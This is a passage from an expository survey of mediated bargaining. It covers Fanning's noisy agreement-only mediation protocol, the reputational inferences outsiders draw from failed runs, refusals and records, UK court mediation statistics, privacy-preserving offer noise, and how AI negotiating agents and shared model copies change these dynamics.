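- A party that hasn't said yes will keep delaying only if 4% of the opponents that have said yes, and are still waiting, give in completely each week.

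Of every 100 opponents, the 25 inflexible ones never say yes, so the first condition adds at least half an opponent to the waiting group each week. The second condition removes 4% of the group each week. When the group has fewer than 12.5 members, more join than leave, so it can't empty. But it must be empty by the date when the last flexible party gives in, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that the mediator's announced terms don't change over time.

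### Staying silent on purpose

The protocol starts to work if the mediator sometimes stays silent even though both sides said yes. Suppose all flexible parties say yes, and when both sides accept a deal, the mediator announces it 79% of the time. Of A's 100 possible opponents, 25 are inflexible, and the mediator always stays silent for these. The mediator announces a deal with about 59 of the 75 flexible ones and stays silent for the other 16. After a silence, A therefore thinks there is a 61% chance (25 out of 41) that B is inflexible.

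In general, the inflexible opponents make up z of the total and the suppressed agreements (1 − z)(1 − b), so A's belief after silence is

s = z / [z + (1 − z)(1 − b)] = z / [1 − (1 − z)b]

At 61%, A still has some reason to hold out, and that makes it less attractive for B to withhold its yes. B's choice affects the outcome only when A is flexible and the mediator would have announced the deal. In those cases B gets 50 by saying yes. If B says nothing, it gets 75 eventually, but has to wait for A to give in. For demands of 75, Fanning's formula for the average value of that later surrender comes to

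25 × (1 + s + s²)

Saying yes is worthwhile as long as this is at most 50, so s can be at most about 62%. The table shows the effect of different values of b when a quarter of parties are inflexible.

| Chance of announcing a deal both accepted | Belief after silence that the other side is inflexible | Longest remaining standoff | Value of making a flexible opponent give in | Does saying yes pay? |
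|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 92 weeks | 39 | Yes |
| 75% | 57% | 56 weeks | 47 | Yes |
| 79% | 61% | 49 weeks | Just under 50 | Barely |
| 90% | 77% | 26 weeks | 59 | No |
| 100% | 100% | None | 75 | No |

A flexible party gets 50 if the mediator announces a deal. If not, it returns to an ordinary standoff, which is worth 25. The chance of a deal is (1 − z)b, so the party's average is 25 + 25 × (1 − z)b. This is about 40 when b is 79%, compared with 25 without a mediator. If the two sides could recognise each other's type, the average would be 44.

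When half of all parties are inflexible, b is at most 38%, and the average is 30, compared with 25 without a mediator and 38 if types were recognisable. In both cases b is also the share of the possible improvement that the protocol achieves. The protocol gives up the rest to get flexible parties to say yes.

These figures come from Fanning's 2019 draft. The published 2021 article keeps the result that the protocol needs noise, and its appendix uses the same formula for s.

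Reluctant opponents and noise can produce the same belief, but only one of them works, because reluctance splits the flexible parties into two groups with different beliefs. No single rate of giving in can keep both groups waiting. With noise, every flexible party has said yes and heard nothing back, so they all share one belief.

Fanning points out that the noise could arise by accident, from messages that go astray or that the mediator misunderstands. To get a b of 79%, each side's yes would have to go missing about 11% of the time. A human mediator who sometimes misreads a hint might therefore do better than one who never does, though the model doesn't show that real misunderstandings are anywhere near this common.

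A mediator who wants to close as many deals as possible will find it hard to stay silent once both sides have said yes, because all three would then prefer an announcement. But if the parties expect the mediator to announce every such agreement, the noise disappears and they no longer have a reason to say yes. Fanning concludes that mediators should not have an incentive to reach early agreements, and suggests that this may help explain why clients usually pay them by the hour.

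Babcock and Landeo's escrow increased settlements in a laboratory experiment without any such noise, but the participants were hiding facts about a claim and had no inflexible opponents to imitate.

### Larger demands leave more room for a mediator

In Fanning's model, a mediator is most useful when the two sides are far apart. The next table shows the results of the noisy protocol for three pairs of equal demands, with a quarter of parties inflexible.

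| Each side's demand | Longest standoff without a mediator | Average without a mediator | Average with the noisy protocol | Noise can help if the share of inflexible parties is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 weeks | 40 | 44 | 41% |
| 75 | 139 weeks | 25 | 40 | 62% |
| 90 | Over ten years | 10 | 38 | 84% |

A party that gives in to a demand for 90 out of 100 keeps only 10, so it loses little by waiting and can hold out for years. An opponent that withheld its yes would have to wait just as long to benefit. With demands of 60, flexible parties give in much sooner, so an opponent that withholds its yes benefits quickly.

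Large demands are still bad for both sides, as the fourth column shows. The table holds demands fixed, but parties may be able to choose which inflexible demand to imitate. Fanning finds that in this case, improving mediation for the largest demands can lead flexible parties to make those demands more often, leaving both sides worse off than with no mediator.

The appendix to the published article offers a way around this when inflexible parties are rare. The mediator varies the chance of announcing a deal, and the deal's terms, for each pair of demands. This raises the payoffs from all the demands that flexible parties already make by just enough that nobody wants to switch demands. Both sides then gain, but the mediator has to know a great deal about them.

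The protocol can work between unequal opponents. If A demands 75 and B demands 70, B is stronger, because giving in would leave A with more than it would leave B. When a quarter of parties are inflexible, A gets 30 on average without a mediator and B gets 34. A mediator who proposes an even split and announces 66% of the accepted deals raises both averages to 40. But the noisy protocol fails if one side is almost certainly inflexible. The standoff would then end so quickly that the mediator would have to offer each flexible party nearly its full demand to win acceptance, which is impossible for both at once.

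When inflexible parties are extremely rare and the two sides differ in patience or in their demands, the protocol has almost no standoff to end, because Abreu and Gul showed earlier that the weaker side gives in almost immediately even without a mediator.

### When a compromise makes new deals possible

Everyone who settles in Fanning's model could have settled without the compromise, because a flexible party can always accept 25 in the end. Suppose instead that A and B would each rather have no deal than take less than 40. Neither will accept 25, so without a compromise they never settle. If the mediator proposes 50, B gains nothing by withholding agreement, because A won't respond by accepting 25. Both therefore say yes, and the protocol works without noise.

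Jarque and colleagues apply their system of standing secret offers to a population in which some parties could accept 25 and others couldn't. They calculate the average joint gain, allowing for delay, when reservation values are evenly spread up to 75. The table converts their results to a dispute over 100.

| Parties that could accept 25 | Joint gain if only 25 and 75 are possible | If 50 is also possible | If 37.5 and 62.5 are possible too |
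|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 11% | 3.4 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 12.8 | 7.5 |
| 27% | 12.0 | 16.1 | No such equilibrium |
| 33% | 16.7 | 16.7 | No such equilibrium |

The compromise adds most to the joint gain when no party could accept the opponent's full demand. It adds less as more parties could accept that demand, and nothing by the time a third of them could. Above a third, no equilibrium uses the compromise. Fanning's model is the extreme case, in which every party that can concede anything can accept the opponent's full demand.

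Offering more compromises lowers the joint gain in these calculations. Extra prices let more pairs find mutually acceptable terms, but parties then move down one step at a time, which slows every deal. With nine possible prices and 11% of parties able to accept 25, the joint gain falls back to 3.4, the same as with no compromise. A go-between should probably make one well-placed proposal rather than offer a long menu.

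The parties may not use the compromise even where it helps. If A expects B to ignore it, A has no reason to offer it, so the original standoff always remains an equilibrium. Fanning adds that it isn't clear the mediator causes the improvement, because Jarque and colleagues compare mediation only with that standoff. Without a mediator, the parties in their model might also behave in other ways, some of them more efficient.

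Copic and Ponsati, in *Robust bilateral trade and mediated bargaining*, let traders submit any price and again have the mediator keep bids secret until they are compatible. They study equilibria in which no trader would want to bid differently even after learning the other's reservation value. In these equilibria, every buyer and seller with room for a deal eventually reach one, but only after enough delay to discourage exaggeration. A buyer who pretends to have a low limit has to wait longer.

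That delay may achieve no more than a much simpler procedure. *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (Čopič and Ponsati Obiols, 2016) proved that when traders are indifferent to risk, the best procedures with this kind of robustness give them the same payoffs as drawing a price at random and letting each side accept or refuse it.

Whether an agreement-only protocol needs noise depends on why each side is holding out. A go-between that always reports mutual concessions can work for two companies that would go bankrupt on each other's terms. But if both could survive either outcome and are only pretending otherwise, they need a go-between that sometimes stays silent even when both concede.

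### A mediator who waits

The noisy protocol makes a single attempt at agreement and then leaves the parties in their standoff. Fanning (2023), in *Optimal Dynamic Mediation*, asks how a mediator should communicate throughout a dispute to best serve flexible parties. The mediator should ask for both sides' positions immediately but spread the suggestions out over time. Agreements between two flexible parties should come early, and for a while the mediator should suggest none that involve an inflexible party.

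This mediator also tells flexible parties when to give up. If A has said yes and B hasn't, the mediator eventually advises A to accept 25. This advice helps A, but it helps a flexible B that is pretending to be inflexible even more, because B then gets 75. Delaying the advice therefore hurts a bluffer more than an honest party, provided inflexible parties aren't too common.

The draft's equations give exact dates for the dispute over 100. When half of all parties are inflexible:

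- The mediator settles 54% of the flexible pairs at 50 on the first day.
- By the fourteenth week, 89% of them have settled.
- Only then does the mediator start telling flexible parties to give in to inflexible ones. Two-thirds of those parties hear this at once, and the others over the following weeks.
- Every dispute with at least one flexible party is over by week 42.

A flexible party gets an average of about 32 this way, compared with 30 under the simple noisy protocol. The dates are also harder to exploit than they may look. A flexible party that hears nothing becomes increasingly convinced that its opponent is inflexible, until its belief reaches about 90% just before the fourteenth week. It keeps waiting because a settlement at 50 should come soon if the opponent is flexible. If it then hears no advice to give in, its belief drops back to 75%.

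For two equally placed parties who care only about the average amount they receive, even this mediator helps only if the share of inflexible parties is smaller than the share each side demands. If each side demands 75, fewer than 75% of parties must be inflexible for the mediator to help. Fanning also shows that the best mediator for such a pair favours neither side.

Mediation is more useful to parties who dislike risk. In a standoff, a flexible party gets 75 if its opponent gives in and 25 if it gives in itself. A risk-averse party prefers a guaranteed 50 to this gamble, so a mediator who replaces the two extremes with an even split can help even when most parties are inflexible.

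Settling can also be better for both sides when a dispute covers several issues that they value differently. Suppose A assigns 70 points to keeping a house and 30 to keeping a business, while B assigns 30 to the house and 70 to the business. An even chance of winning both is worth 50 points to each, but if A takes the house and B takes the business, each gets 70.

### The power to impose a result

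Fanning also compares mediation with a process run by an imaginary designer, who asks each side whether it is flexible or inflexible and then enforces an outcome, which can be permanent disagreement. Two flexible parties get 50 each, and a flexible party facing an inflexible one gets 25. If both claim to be inflexible, the designer forbids them from ever settling.

This ban deters bluffing. Suppose half of all parties are inflexible. A flexible party that tells the truth gets 50 half the time and 25 the other half, averaging 37.5. If it claims to be inflexible, it gets 75 half the time and nothing the other half, which also averages 37.5. It therefore has no reason to lie, so every dispute with a flexible party can end on the first day. Under mediation, a bluffer that met a truly inflexible opponent could still accept 25.

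If inflexible parties are rarer, the ban affects bluffers less often, so the designer needs a further deterrent. When a quarter of parties are inflexible, the designer can deter bluffing by permanently blocking 25% of the deals between a flexible and an inflexible party. When both parties demand 75, the average payoffs to a flexible party are as follows.

| Share of parties that are inflexible | No mediator | Noisy protocol | Best mediator | Designer who can impose a result | If types were recognisable |
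|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 39.9 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 25 | 29.8 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 80% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 30 |

The designer's advantage over a mediator is largest when mediators help least. When 80% of parties are inflexible, no mediator can improve on the standoff, but the designer removes all the unnecessary delay. Fanning concludes that the parties' freedom to ignore a mediator is a much greater obstacle than the secrecy of their types. But in the one-shot conflict game of Hörner and colleagues, the power to enforce a settlement added nothing.

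It is hard to imagine a real institution that could enforce the designer's ban on settling after both parties bluff. Both would soon want to settle anyway, and neither would have any reason to sue the other for breaking the ban. Fanning notes that courts don't usually enforce a contract when nobody has been harmed. If an ordinary arbitrator instead imposed a division on two inflexible parties, at least one would get terms it considers worse than no deal, so it would refuse to take part.

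### What software agents would need

None of these models is about software, so the requirements below are inferences from them. The requirements apply to agents that could accept their opponent's terms but pretend they can't.

A conventional secure computation of AND announces every agreement, which makes it the noiseless protocol that Fanning proved useless for ending a standoff. Designers who remove every lost message and misunderstanding also remove the noise that might have made a human mediator effective, so they would have to add it back deliberately.

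Two agents could do this without a go-between. Each would enter a yes or no and a random whole number from 0 to 99. The computation would add the numbers, keep the remainder after dividing by 100, and output a deal only if both agents said yes and the remainder was below 79. As long as one agent chooses its number at random, the other can't influence the remainder. Either agent can guarantee "no deal" by entering no, so the function passes Asharov and colleagues' test for complete fairness.

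Agents using a mediator or a secure server would need some assurance that the draw is genuine. Yamaguchi, an economist who studies biased intermediaries, points out that in many real situations the intermediary shares interests with one of the parties. It could suppress a deal to help that party and blame the noise. To reassure the agents, the intermediary could make its draw before taking any answers and publish a sealed commitment to it, but it would have to keep the commitment sealed until the dispute was over. If it opened the commitment right after a silence and the draw would have allowed a deal, an agent that had said yes would know that its opponent had refused.

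The agents must also be unable to run the protocol again after a silence. Software could repeat it within a second, and each run with fresh noise would make a suppressed agreement more likely to come out. If b is 79%, two willing agents have a 4.4% chance of hearing silence twice. If a quarter of agents are inflexible, an agent that said yes both times and heard silence would be 88% sure that its opponent was inflexible. Making an agent with that belief give in is worth about 67, well above the 50 from a compromise, so flexible agents would go back to withholding their yes. A limit on attempts doesn't help if the agents can start again with another go-between.

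The protocol can offer a second chance if this is planned from the start. Like Fanning's best mediator, the program could take each agent's answer once, choose a random date for any announcement, and answer no further questions until then. Agents that bargain in milliseconds would still have to lose something by waiting, because in these models a flexible party gives in to avoid that loss.

The right amount of noise depends on how common inflexible agents are. If they make up 1% of the population and demands are 75, the protocol can announce 99.4% of accepted deals, and flexible agents get nearly 50 on average. If the designer doesn't know the share of inflexible agents, announcing too few deals is safer than announcing too many. Announcing 38% of accepted deals works as long as no more than half of the agents are inflexible, but if the true share is a quarter, flexible agents average only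 32 instead of 40.

Owners could invalidate this calculation, because they can easily make an agent inflexible. An owner only has to instruct the agent never to accept less than 75 and then give up the ability to change the instruction. Fanning treats the share of inflexible parties as fixed, but if many owners did this, the share could become too high for any mediator to help.

The program might then need the power to impose a result. Making accepted deals binding is easier than enforcing the other rule Fanning's designer imposes, which prevents two parties from ever settling if both claimed to be inflexible. Software could enforce that ban only if it controlled every way the parties could reach a deal. The ban has no effect if the owners can still telephone each other and agree on terms.

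## What later opponents and onlookers can still infer

Later opponents and other onlookers never see the answers A and B gave the go-between, but they may hear that A and B used a go-between and what the result was.

### A failed run

Suppose C, who will negotiate with A next month, hears that a go-between proposed an even split to A and B and then announced that there was no deal. At least one of them said no, but C can't tell which. If 40% of parties are inflexible and every flexible party says yes, 36 of every 100 pairs settle and 64 don't. A is inflexible in 40 of those 64, so C's estimate that A is inflexible rises from 40% to 62.5%. C's estimate for B rises by the same amount.

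A failed run therefore makes both sides look tougher to outsiders, even a side that said yes. The effect is weaker if the go-between randomly stays silent on some occasions when both sides accept. If it does so half the time, 82 of the 100 pairs fail to settle, and C's estimate rises only to 49%.

If A tells C that B refused, A also reveals that it said yes, because only a party that said yes learns the other's answer.

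Written proof, such as the affidavits from Fair Outcomes described earlier, can undo this protection. A party that had entered an aggressive figure could show its affidavit to C, and C might then suspect every party that showed nothing. Miller and Gertner describe the general argument that the party with the most favourable evidence reveals it first, then the party with the next best, until silence looks bad. They add that the argument fails if the audience isn't sure that a silent party has anything to show. A go-between that wants to keep failed concessions from outsiders should therefore give the parties no written proof.

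### An agreement

C learns more from a deal at 50, because an inflexible party would have refused it. The probability C assigns to A being inflexible therefore falls to zero, just as if A had offered 50 openly. If the terms are kept confidential, C can still infer that A conceded, but not by how much.

When the price is the midpoint of two sealed bids, outsiders learn less than the parties do. Each party can work out the other's bid from the price and its own bid. An outsider who sees a settlement at £11,000 can tell that the payer was willing to pay at least that much, but can't work out the payer's exact bid without knowing the other bid.

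Fanning's model of a standoff gives an idea of what A's record is worth. Suppose A is flexible, A and C each demand 75 in their new dispute, and 40% of opponents like C are inflexible.

| What C has heard about A | C's estimate that A is inflexible | A's average from a standoff with C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 25 |
| A failed run | 62.5% | 43 |
| An agreement at 50 | 0% | 25 |

In this model, the side with the weaker reputation gives in at the start just often enough to make the two reputations equal. After a failed run, C gives in at the start in 36% of cases. A gets 75 in those cases and averages 25 in the rest, for an overall average of 43.

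A reputation for toughness thus helps only while it is stronger than the opponent's. If A had no reputation before, settling with B leaves it no worse off than having no record. But an insurer that claimants already thought 62.5% likely to be inflexible would, by settling, lose 18 points in every later dispute. If it expects hundreds more claims, it may do better to refuse a fair compromise.

So conceding together replaces a reputation for never yielding with a reputation for yielding when the other side does, which could be useful. An agreement at 50 shows that A will take 50, but not that A would take 25 from an opponent who held out. As the previous section explained, an opponent gains nothing by holding out against a party that would rather have no deal than 25. A can show that it has this preference only by refusing to give in after failed runs. Its record would then contain even splits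 and disputes that ended without a deal, but no surrenders. A party that would really accept 25 can fake this record only by losing 25 each time it walks away.

A joint announcement also hides who moved first. A union leader can tell members that the employer gave up as much as the union did, which would be harder to argue after an open offer.

### Refusing to take part

A could avoid both outcomes by staying away, but C may hear about that too. Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, analysed what others should conclude from a refusal. In their model, a procedure goes ahead only if everyone votes for it. If someone votes no, the parties return to their ordinary dispute, and the others have new beliefs about whoever refused.

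Cramton and Palfrey argue that when someone refuses to take part, the others should look for a group whose members would gain by refusing if everyone recognised them, while everyone outside the group would still prefer to take part. If such a group exists, a refusal is a credible sign that the person belongs to it.

One of their examples is a lawsuit. In a version with invented numbers, the defendant has either a 20% or a 60% chance of being found liable, and the plaintiff's loss is either $100,000 or $200,000. Only the defendant knows the true chance, and only the plaintiff knows the true loss. All the possibilities are equally likely, a trial would cost each side $35,000, and a go-between proposes a settlement of $50,000.

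If plaintiffs learned nothing from a refusal, they would all respond to it by going to trial. A defendant with the stronger defence would then pay $65,000 on average, so it would rather settle for $50,000. But if plaintiffs take a refusal as a sign of a strong defence, those who lost $100,000 will drop the case, because they would expect to win only $20,000. The defendant with the stronger defence then pays only $37,500 on average, so it refuses to settle. A defendant with the weaker defence still prefers to settle, because refusing would cost it $77,500 on average. Plaintiffs who lost $200,000 can then infer that only defendants with weak defences accept, and they will want more than $50,000.

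Refusing can also backfire. In another of Cramton and Palfrey's examples, a buyer and a seller who reject a procedure can still pay an arbitrator to verify their reservation values and split the gain. A seller who refuses the procedure may appear to have a high minimum price. The buyer then expects too little gain to justify the cost of arbitration, and the seller loses the sale.

C learns more about A from an open refusal than from a failed run, because C knows who refused. If only inflexible parties refuse, one refusal is enough to convince C that A is inflexible. But flexible parties then have a reason to refuse too, and the more of them do, the less C can infer from a refusal.

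### Suggesting the protocol

Cramton and Palfrey assume that an uninformed outsider proposes the procedure, so the proposal reveals nothing. If A proposes it, B and anyone watching will wonder why. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Call for Evidence on Dispute Resolution in England and Wales* records some respondents' view that parties see settling without a court battle as a form of capitulation.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 parties are inflexible and never suggest the protocol, while half of the 60 flexible parties do. If A suggests it, A must be flexible. Staying quiet raises the chance that A is inflexible from 40% to 57%, because 40 of the 70 parties who stay quiet are inflexible.

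An inflexible party could suggest the protocol at little risk, since it can secretly say no. If a fifth of inflexible parties did so, 8 of every 38 suggestions would come from them, and a suggestion would no longer prove that a party is flexible. The remedies below are meant to go further by making it normal for every kind of party to take part.

### Agreeing before any dispute

In 1984, CPR, a dispute-resolution institute, launched a pledge to explore negotiation or mediation before full-scale litigation in disputes with other signatories. More than 4,000 companies have signed it, according to CPR's article *The Power of the CPR Pledge*. Steven Greenspan of United Technologies describes a multi-million-dollar dispute that was heading for court until the company noticed that its opponent had also signed. The two sides mediated six weeks later and settled. The article suggests that the pledge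 helps by removing the fear of looking weak.

One company still had to mention the pledge, but both had signed it before they had a case to worry about. Greenspan's story is a single success chosen by the pledge's sponsor, and the article gives no settlement rate for disputes between signatories. The pledge also lets either side go to court if it thinks a dispute is unsuitable.

Putting an escrow clause in a contract can itself send a signal. Miller and Gertner suggest that a company that raises dispute procedures during contract talks may seem to expect a breach, and they compare this to asking for a prenuptial agreement. A pledge to thousands of companies avoids this problem because it doesn't single out any partner.

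### Defaults and compulsion

When mediation is the default, neither side has to suggest it. In May 2021 the courts service for England and Wales began registering people for free telephone mediation in online claims between £500 and £10,000 unless they opted out. Previously both sides had to opt in. The courts service (HMCTS, 2023) found that referrals to mediation rose only from 17% to 21% of claims, and the share of mediations that settled didn't change. It rewrote its explanation of mediation at the same time, so the default may not account for all of the rise.

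Only 31% of defendants accepted mediation under the default, up from 27% before, so accepting was still unusual enough to reveal something about the defendant. The website asked the claimant about mediation only if the defendant had already agreed, so any claimant who was asked knew the defendant's answer. An agreement-only protocol should ask both sides at the same time.

Fear of looking weak may not have been the main obstacle. HMCTS interviewed 32 users, 14 of whom had opted out. The reasons it lists for opting out include certainty of being right, wanting a day in court and distrust of the other side, but not fear of looking weak. However, people may be reluctant to admit that fear, and someone who will probably never sue again has little reputation to protect.

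Mediation later became compulsory for small claims. According to Parallel Parliament, a website covering the UK Parliament, courts referred 81,206 cases from August 2024 to August 2025, 56,268 mediations took place, and 19,536 cases settled. The settlement rate was 35% of mediations held, down from 55% in 2021, when mediation was voluntary. But the number of settlements rose from about 11,500 in 2021, so compulsion brought in many people who were less willing to settle, and some of them settled anyway. The number of claims may also have changed, and some of the extra cases might have settled without mediation.

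These figures suggest that compulsion hides willingness to settle better than a default does, but they come from ordinary telephone mediations, so they don't show how well a compulsory sealed protocol would work. When everyone has to attend, nobody can learn anything about A from its attendance, and a party that doesn't want to settle can still say no. Some parties may have found a way to avoid mediation anyway, since almost a third of the referred cases were not mediated.

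Compulsion can't hide the result, however. If A settles at 50, C learns as much as it would have from a voluntary run.

### What twenty runs reveal

Observers can infer little about how A usually answers from one result, but they can infer a lot from a long record. Suppose A takes part in 20 runs that everyone knows about, against different opponents who each say yes 60% of the time. A would reach about 12 agreements if it always said yes, and about 6 if it said yes half the time.

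An onlooker who starts out thinking these two policies equally likely should be 98% sure after 12 agreements that A always says yes, and 98% sure after 6 that A says yes half the time. Nine agreements would leave the onlooker undecided. Guessing the likelier policy is right 65% of the time after one run and about 92% after 20.

Once onlookers are convinced that A always says yes, they can also infer from the record that A's opponent said no in every failed negotiation.

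Noise gives some protection. If the go-between announces only half of the double acceptances, the expected total after 20 runs is 6 if A always says yes and 3 if A says yes half the time, and the best guess between the two is right about 80% of the time. Hiding the failed runs from the public helps more. Onlookers who see 12 agreements but don't know how many runs there were can't tell whether A said yes every time in 20 runs or half the time in 40.

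### When outsiders can see the offers

Haggling reveals more than a yes or no because it produces a series of offers. In Rani's simulations, published in July 2026, cryptography hides the agent's budget from an outsider who only watches, but the outsider still sees every offer, the time between offers, the number of rounds and the outcome. Roy and Singh point out that a fast reply can suggest that the terms are already acceptable.

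Random variation in the offers made these budgets much harder to estimate. The budgets ranged from $2,000 to $8,000, so an estimate within 5% of the range was off by less than $300. The variation is largest in the opening round and shrinks towards the end so that it doesn't spoil a deal that is nearly done. The next table shows the effect of different amounts of variation.

| Maximum variation (Rani's scale) | Budgets estimated correctly | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
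|---|---|---|
| None | About 83% | 97.0% |
| 0.05 | 68.5% | 93.2% |
| 0.10 | 56.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.25 | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| 0.50 | 30.0% | 90.5% |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 90.5% |

The first small amounts of variation cause most of the lost agreements, and adding more loses few further deals. Even with the most variation, the prediction models are right more than twice as often as they would be if they always guessed the middle. Rani also tested a model that adapted to the randomised offers, and it did only slightly better than one that hadn't (34.1% against 32.5%).

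The variation made negotiations about 43% longer. It also raised the agents' score, which is the final price divided by the agent's limit, from 0.890 to 0.908. Rani reports this as a slight improvement, but for a buyer, a higher score means a worse deal. With a budget of $5,000, the average price would rise from $4,450 to $4,540.

Rani also proves a formal guarantee based on differential privacy, a mathematical standard for how much an output can reveal. For two budgets that differ by no more than a chosen distance, and any set S of possible offer sequences,

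Pr(offers in S with the first budget) ≤ e^ε × Pr(offers in S with the second budget) + δ

When ε and δ are close to zero, an outsider can barely tell the two budgets apart. In Rani's formula, ε grows each round by the chosen distance divided by the size of the variation. The study uses a distance of 1 and a minimum variation of 0.05, so the last round alone can add 20. Since e^20 is about 485 million, the guarantee then rules out almost nothing. The proof also assumes that agents cap their offers at a public ceiling, whereas the simulated agents capped them at their secret budgets. Rani acknowledges that ε may be large and that the proof doesn't cover the agents as tested, so the case for the method depends on the simulations.

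The simulations don't include an outsider who follows one agent through many negotiations. Rani warns that such an outsider could work out the agent's budget despite the random variation in its offers. If the budget stays the same and the variation is fresh each time, averaging the offers from 25 negotiations shrinks the random part to a fifth of its typical size in a single offer.

Even a protocol that takes one sealed answer from each side can leak information through its timing. If the go-between announces a deal as soon as the second answer arrives, a deal within minutes suggests that both sides were eager. The go-between can prevent this by announcing every result at a fixed time.

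### When the negotiators are AI agents

Copies of an AI model can negotiate for thousands of owners at once. If the copies share a policy, onlookers can combine their records, and one known run from each of 20 copies reveals as much as 20 known runs from one agent. An opponent may not need public records, because it can often rent the same model and try proposals on it in private. These tests don't reveal the owner's limit or instructions, but they may reveal the model's habits. In the experiments by Bergemann and colleagues described earlier, o3 had a recognisable style of opening high and conceding quickly.

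Agents may also keep records that human negotiators wouldn't. Roy and Singh's system stores the inputs, reasoning and outcome of every decision, and links the entries so that nobody can alter one unnoticed. In a study with 45 participants, average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5 when people could see such records, so owners will probably want them. But the record of a failed run would include the yes that the go-between kept secret, along with proof that the entry is genuine. C could obtain that record through a leak or a court order. An agent could also volunteer flattering entries, which creates the same problem as Fair Outcomes' affidavits.

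These features could make reputational deadlock worse or easier to avoid. Neither Rani nor Roy and Singh tested agents against later opponents who knew the agents' records, so the arguments for both possibilities rest on reasoning alone.

Deadlock could get worse because one copy's concession affects all the others. Suppose a compromise gains one owner 25 points but lowers the expected result for each of 1,000 other copies by 0.1 points. The owners lose a net 75 points, so a developer that cares about all its customers might train the model to refuse. Permanent records would add to the pressure to refuse, because a secret acceptance might be revealed years later. An owner could also use a program that others can read to prove that its agent will never accept less than 75 points.

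Onlookers who have already seen thousands of runs of an AI agent learn almost nothing from one more concession. A copy with a well-known policy has no reputation for toughness left to protect, so it gains little by bluffing. Its developer could openly choose a policy of matching concessions and never conceding alone. Thousands of copies would establish a record of following this policy much faster than a human negotiator could, and a program whose code others can read might prove it without any record. Conditional disclosure between such programs, discussed earlier, also relies on being able to check what an agent will do.

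The forum post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that trust could also spread through intermediaries. One agent might trust a second because they share many components, and the second might trust a third because of their past dealings. The first and third could then verify an agreement through the second.

According to the post, though, AI agents may not find each other easy to read. Large trained models may be as opaque as human brains, and models from different developers may have less in common than two people do. Even a component that looks trustworthy could serve a dishonest plan elsewhere in the system. If C can't read A's program, it has to judge A by its record, and it can't infer from an agreement at 50 whether A would also have conceded alone.
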